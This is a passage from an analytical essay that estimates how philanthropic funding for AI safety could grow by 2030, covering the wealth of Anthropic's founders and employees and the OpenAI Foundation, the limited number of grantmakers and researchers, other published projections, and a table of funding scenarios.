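The model's estimates for the early years are too low. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, more than twice the model's total for 2027. Part of the difference comes from the strict definition of AI safety, and part from the gap between commitments and payments. But even if all of Coefficient Giving's grants ran for three years, it would still pay out about $506 million in 2026. The model's total for 2025 is also well below the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed that year.

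The 17-fold jump in 2028 overstates the likely increase because the $6.84 billion comes entirely from the two new sources and omits Coefficient Giving and all other existing funders. Adding the cautious estimate for 2026 to the 2028 figure gives about $8.3 billion, which would be almost six times the 2026 level.

The founders' pool has grown since July. Sataua's October valuation of their pledges, about $79 billion, was almost the same as the model's, but at the November listing price they were worth $112 billion. If everything else in the model stays fixed, the founders' yearly contribution rises in proportion:

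$3.68 billion × 112 / 78.3 = $5.3 billion

The total for both sources becomes $8.4 billion. This updates one input and is not evidence that the founders will give that much. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and at $87.64 two trading days later. At those prices, the founders' contribution in the model would be $6.2 billion and $5.6 billion respectively. The $0.6 billion difference is more than the model's funding for the whole field in 2027.

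Anthropic's listing supports the model's timing. Canelakes reports that the founders must wait up to 365 days after 18 November 2026 to sell all their shares, though they may be able to sell some after about 180 days. So 2028 would be the first full year they could sell freely. Most other holders have to wait up to 180 days, so employees could start giving substantial amounts in 2027.

The model's result of $6.84 billion excludes donations by Anthropic employees. Chuzeville estimates their pool at $10.9 billion, but TechCrunch's later estimate of their pledges and Anthropic's match comes to about $70 billion at a share price of $87.64. Many employees give through donor-advised funds, which pay out around a quarter of their assets a year, according to Fortune (2026). At that rate, employees would give $17.5 billion a year to all causes. If a tenth went to AI safety, it would add $1.75 billion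 to the model's result. However, donor-advised funds have no minimum payout, and the average payout rate is weak evidence of how quickly people will give away a sudden fortune.

The July model also leaves out the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, whose shares were worth about $74 billion on 23 November. Anthropic has not announced when the fund will start giving money away. If the fund paid out 5 percent a year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, it would add about $0.4 billion a year.

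The estimate for the OpenAI Foundation is the least convincing part of the model. The model's pool of $221.5 billion is close to the value of the foundation's stake in OpenAI in May 2026, though $26.8 billion of the stake consisted of rights to shares at the end of 2025, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). But the projected $3.17 billion a year for AI safety is about three times what the foundation plans to give to all causes in its first year of large grants, and 24 times the AI resilience grants it was finalising in June.

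Past giving by very rich people suggests an even lower payout rate. According to a discussion in Asterisk, they give away 1 to 1.5 percent of their assets a year, and this rate held through two earlier waves of philanthropy. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* quotes Nick Allardice of GiveDirectly, who uses 1.2 percent. At that rate, the model's two sources would give $3.6 billion a year to all causes, about half of what the model projects they would give to AI safety alone.

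That rate is based on rich people's total wealth, so it may be too low for money already set aside for charity. Foundations and donor-advised funds pay out their assets at several times that rate. But most of the founders' wealth is not yet in either, and the OpenAI Foundation gave away only about $41 million in 2025. So far, the evidence fits a slow start better than a jump in 2028.

### How much the field can use

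The argument that AI safety cannot absorb much more money starts with the small number of grantmakers. The usual estimate is that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants in earnest. In 2025, a Coefficient Giving team with three investigators moved about $140 million, or $47 million per investigator. At that pace, 30 to 60 people could move $1.4 billion to $2.8 billion a year, and moving $6.84 billion would take about 147 people.

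Staff counts give a less favourable result. The November edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that its 13 funders have the equivalent of 140 full-time AI safety staff, including a share of operations and communications staff. These funders expect to give $1,852 million in 2026, or about $13 million per person. At that rate, giving $6.84 billion would require around 520 staff. The *Bulletin* also counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI-focused grant teams alone, so the estimate of 30 to 60 for the whole field is either out of date or covers only senior decision-makers.

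Several funders already have plenty of money per employee. The OpenAI Foundation has three publicly named people working on AI resilience. Each would have to oversee more than $80 million in 2026 to reach the *Bulletin*'s forecast, and the same three would each have to oversee more than $1 billion in 2028 to reach the model's $3.17 billion.

Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact. When its technical safety team tripled, the amount it granted roughly tripled too, with no clear fall in quality. This is good evidence that the field still had worthwhile projects but lacked people to find and assess them. It also suggests that grantmaking capacity can grow quickly, because a few new hires can direct hundreds of millions of dollars.

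A shortage of researchers may be harder to fix than a shortage of grantmakers. The field had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025. At $600,000 per person, $6.84 billion would pay for 11,400. New grantmakers can learn the job in months, but thousands of new researchers would need people to train and manage them, and many of the best candidates already work for AI companies.

Even so, the model's limit for 2028 may be too low. Philanthropists will probably pay out around $1.1 billion in 2026, more than the $0.92 billion that Chuzeville thinks the field could use in 2028. This would show that donors are willing to exceed the model's limit, but it would be imperfect evidence that the field can use that much, because recipients may take years to spend the money and some may spend it badly.

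The model still implies rapid growth in capacity. A backlog of $20 billion between 2028 and 2032 means that the field uses $14.2 billion of the $34.2 billion available. To reach that amount at a steady rate, capacity has to grow by about 59 percent a year from $0.92 billion, which puts usable funding at $2.3 billion in 2030. The model's total for that year is therefore $6.84 billion if an analyst counts what donors want to give, or $2.3 billion if they count what the field can spend well.

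### Ways around the shortage

Larger grants are the simplest way to give out more money with the same staff. One investigation led to the $160 million grant to Resolution, more than the three-investigator team gave out in all of 2025. In September, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders of new organisations between $200,000 and more than $200 million. Large grants raise total commitments immediately, but spending rises more slowly.

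Faster approval by itself raises yearly funding only temporarily. Suppose a funder receives applications at a steady rate and cuts its decision time from six months to two. In the first year it decides on 16 months of applications instead of 12, so its total rises by a third. The next year it decides on 12 months of applications again. The increase lasts only if faster decisions free up staff to assess more projects, or attract applicants who would otherwise have given up.

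Some funders also let more people make grant decisions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has about 40 "speculators" who can approve urgent grants, with a combined budget of around $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began. Lightcone Commons has 15 part-time evaluators for its first round of about $45 million, and hopes to run a round every month. Monthly rounds of that size would distribute about $540 million a year, if there were enough donors and good applications.

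Spending on computing power could grow far larger than spending on salaries. At $2 per hour each, 100,000 AI chips cost $1.75 billion a year, and a few hundred researchers could conceivably use them all. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* tentatively argues for spending tens of billions of dollars on compute once AI systems can do most AI research. Nobody knows yet whether philanthropists could buy that much at the right moment. If they did, total funding would rise sharply while the number of people in the field barely changed, and much of the money would go to chip owners, including AI companies. An analyst would have to count discounted compute at the price the donor paid, without also counting the discount as the company's own safety spending.

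Campaigns and media can also use large sums quickly, because film studios, advertisers and political consultants already exist. A blockbuster costs $200 million to $300 million to make and market, and Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign spent $1.1 billion. A total that counts only research would exclude all such spending, while the middle scope would include campaigns for AI safety laws.

Charitable records would miss much of the political money. For example, Anthropic has given $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, and Canelakes classifies this as policy spending rather than charity. *We need unhobbled donors* explains that most existing AI safety money is tax-deductible and subject to limits on lobbying. Money given to advocacy groups without those limits is not deductible, and it is scarce.

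How much money the field can absorb also depends on who gives it. According to *We need unhobbled donors*, the evaluator METR cannot take money from the OpenAI Foundation, so a group may have room to grow but be unable to take the largest new donor's money. Some donors could therefore run out of suitable recipients while others still had many, which a single figure for absorptive capacity does not show.

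*Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* suggests that the foundation could use its assets to guarantee socially valuable projects that private investors avoid. A $1 billion guarantee might attract a lot of private money without ever costing the foundation anything. It would appear in a count of grants only if a project failed and the foundation had to pay. Including the full guarantee in a yearly total would be as misleading as including an endowment.

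### Other projections

Most published projections have either a weak method or a very wide range. The Longterm Wiki projects that AI safety funding from all sources will reach $2 billion to $5 billion by 2030, with 40 percent from governments and 50 to 60 percent from companies. That leaves at most 10 percent, or $0.5 billion, for philanthropists and universities combined, which is half of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit in 2026.

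The wiki's projection also conflicts with its own growth rates. Extending them from 2024 to 2030 gives the following, in millions of dollars.

| Payer | 2024 | Yearly growth | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 300 | 50% | 3,417 |
| Philanthropists | 200 | 30% | 965 |
| Governments | 100 | 100% | 6,400 |
| Universities | 50 | 20% | 149 |
| Total | 650 | | 10,931 |

The projected total is more than twice the top of the wiki's range, mainly because government funding doubles every year in the projection. Actual government spending was about the same in 2026 as in 2025.

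*About me and Manifund*, by the head of Manifund, starts from the size of the AI industry instead. It estimates that AI safety received $100 million to $500 million in 2025, and that the world spends about 1,000 times as much on AI. AI spending has been growing two- to fivefold each year. If the ratio held and AI spending doubled every year, safety would receive between $3.2 billion and $16 billion in 2030. With fivefold growth, it would receive more than $300 billion even from the lower starting figure. The head of Manifund expects safety spending to grow faster than AI spending, and compares it with the roughly $10 billion a year spent on climate change. However, the two kinds of spending may not grow together, because AI companies buy more chips when customers pay for their products, which doesn't necessarily raise philanthropists' incomes.

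Forecasting questions have been no more helpful. *Will non-profit funding for AI safety reach 100 billion US dollars* resolves yes if this happens in any year before 2030. In September 2025, traders using play money put the chance at 38 percent. That is hard to take seriously, because $100 billion is about the top of Ransohoff's range for what the new AI donors could give to all causes. Few people seem to have traded on the question, and play money gives them little incentive to correct a bad price.

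Traders gave an 81 percent chance that national governments would together spend over $100 million a year on AI alignment by 2030. The narrow count for 2025 is already about $121 million, but much of that pays for testing models, so the answer depends on what counts as alignment. Traders also gave a 12 percent chance that the US government would spend more than 0.1 percent of its budget on AI safety by 2028. With a federal budget of roughly $7 trillion, that would be $7 billion, or 700 times the yearly funding of the American institute.

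Published budgets suggest much slower growth. The British institute's regular budget stays at about $80 million a year, at October's exchange rate, until March 2030. If Britain spread its additional £120 million over several years and other governments kept their current programmes, governments would provide between $100 million and $200 million in total in 2030. A serious AI accident could change that within months.

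For companies, the only long-term figures are contracts for computing power. If Anthropic spent its roughly $800 billion of commitments evenly over ten years, used half for research, and kept safety at 6 percent of research compute, its safety compute would cost $2.4 billion a year, or $1.2 billion at 3 percent. The contracts may run longer or shorter than ten years, and the shares for research and safety could change, so this shows only that one company's spending on safety compute in 2030 could plausibly exceed all current philanthropic funding for AI safety.

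### Scenarios for 2030

The final table covers only philanthropy. The projection for existing funders starts from the cautious 2026 estimate of $1.4 billion in commitments. The new wealth is about $400 billion: $220 billion at the OpenAI Foundation, $112 billion from Anthropic's founders, and $70 billion from Anthropic's employees and the match on their donations. About 15 percent of what these donors give is assumed to go to AI safety, which is roughly the average of the 21 percent guess for Anthropic and the 8 percent guess for OpenAI, weighted by pool size. Each row keeps the assumptions of the row above except for the change listed.

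| Scenario | Funding in 2030 | Yearly change from 2026 | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retreat | $0.8 billion | −14% | Coefficient Giving returns to its 2025 level, and the new donors give nothing |
| Plateau | $1.4 billion | 0% | Coefficient Giving stays at $1 billion |
| Slow giving | $2.2 billion | 11% | The new donors give away 1.2% of their wealth a year |
| Steady giving | $4.4 billion | 32% | They give away 5% a year |
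| Fast giving | $7.4 billion | 51% | They give away 10% a year |
| Boom | $13.4 billion | 75% | The value of their shares doubles |

These are the amounts donors would give, and the field might not spend them all in the same year. The amounts in the last two rows would require the field to grow by at least 50% a year for four years.

A total between $2 billion and $5 billion seems most likely. The new donors have already set aside much of their wealth, and many of them care about AI safety, so they will probably give more than the usual 1.2 percent. But more than half of the $400 billion belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which has so far given away far less than 5 percent a year. If the foundation's giving stayed below 1 percent a year, reaching even $4.4 billion would depend mainly on Anthropic's founders and employees. Most of the founders' shares will still be locked up for much of 2027,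 so grants made in 2028 will be the first good evidence of how fast they intend to give.
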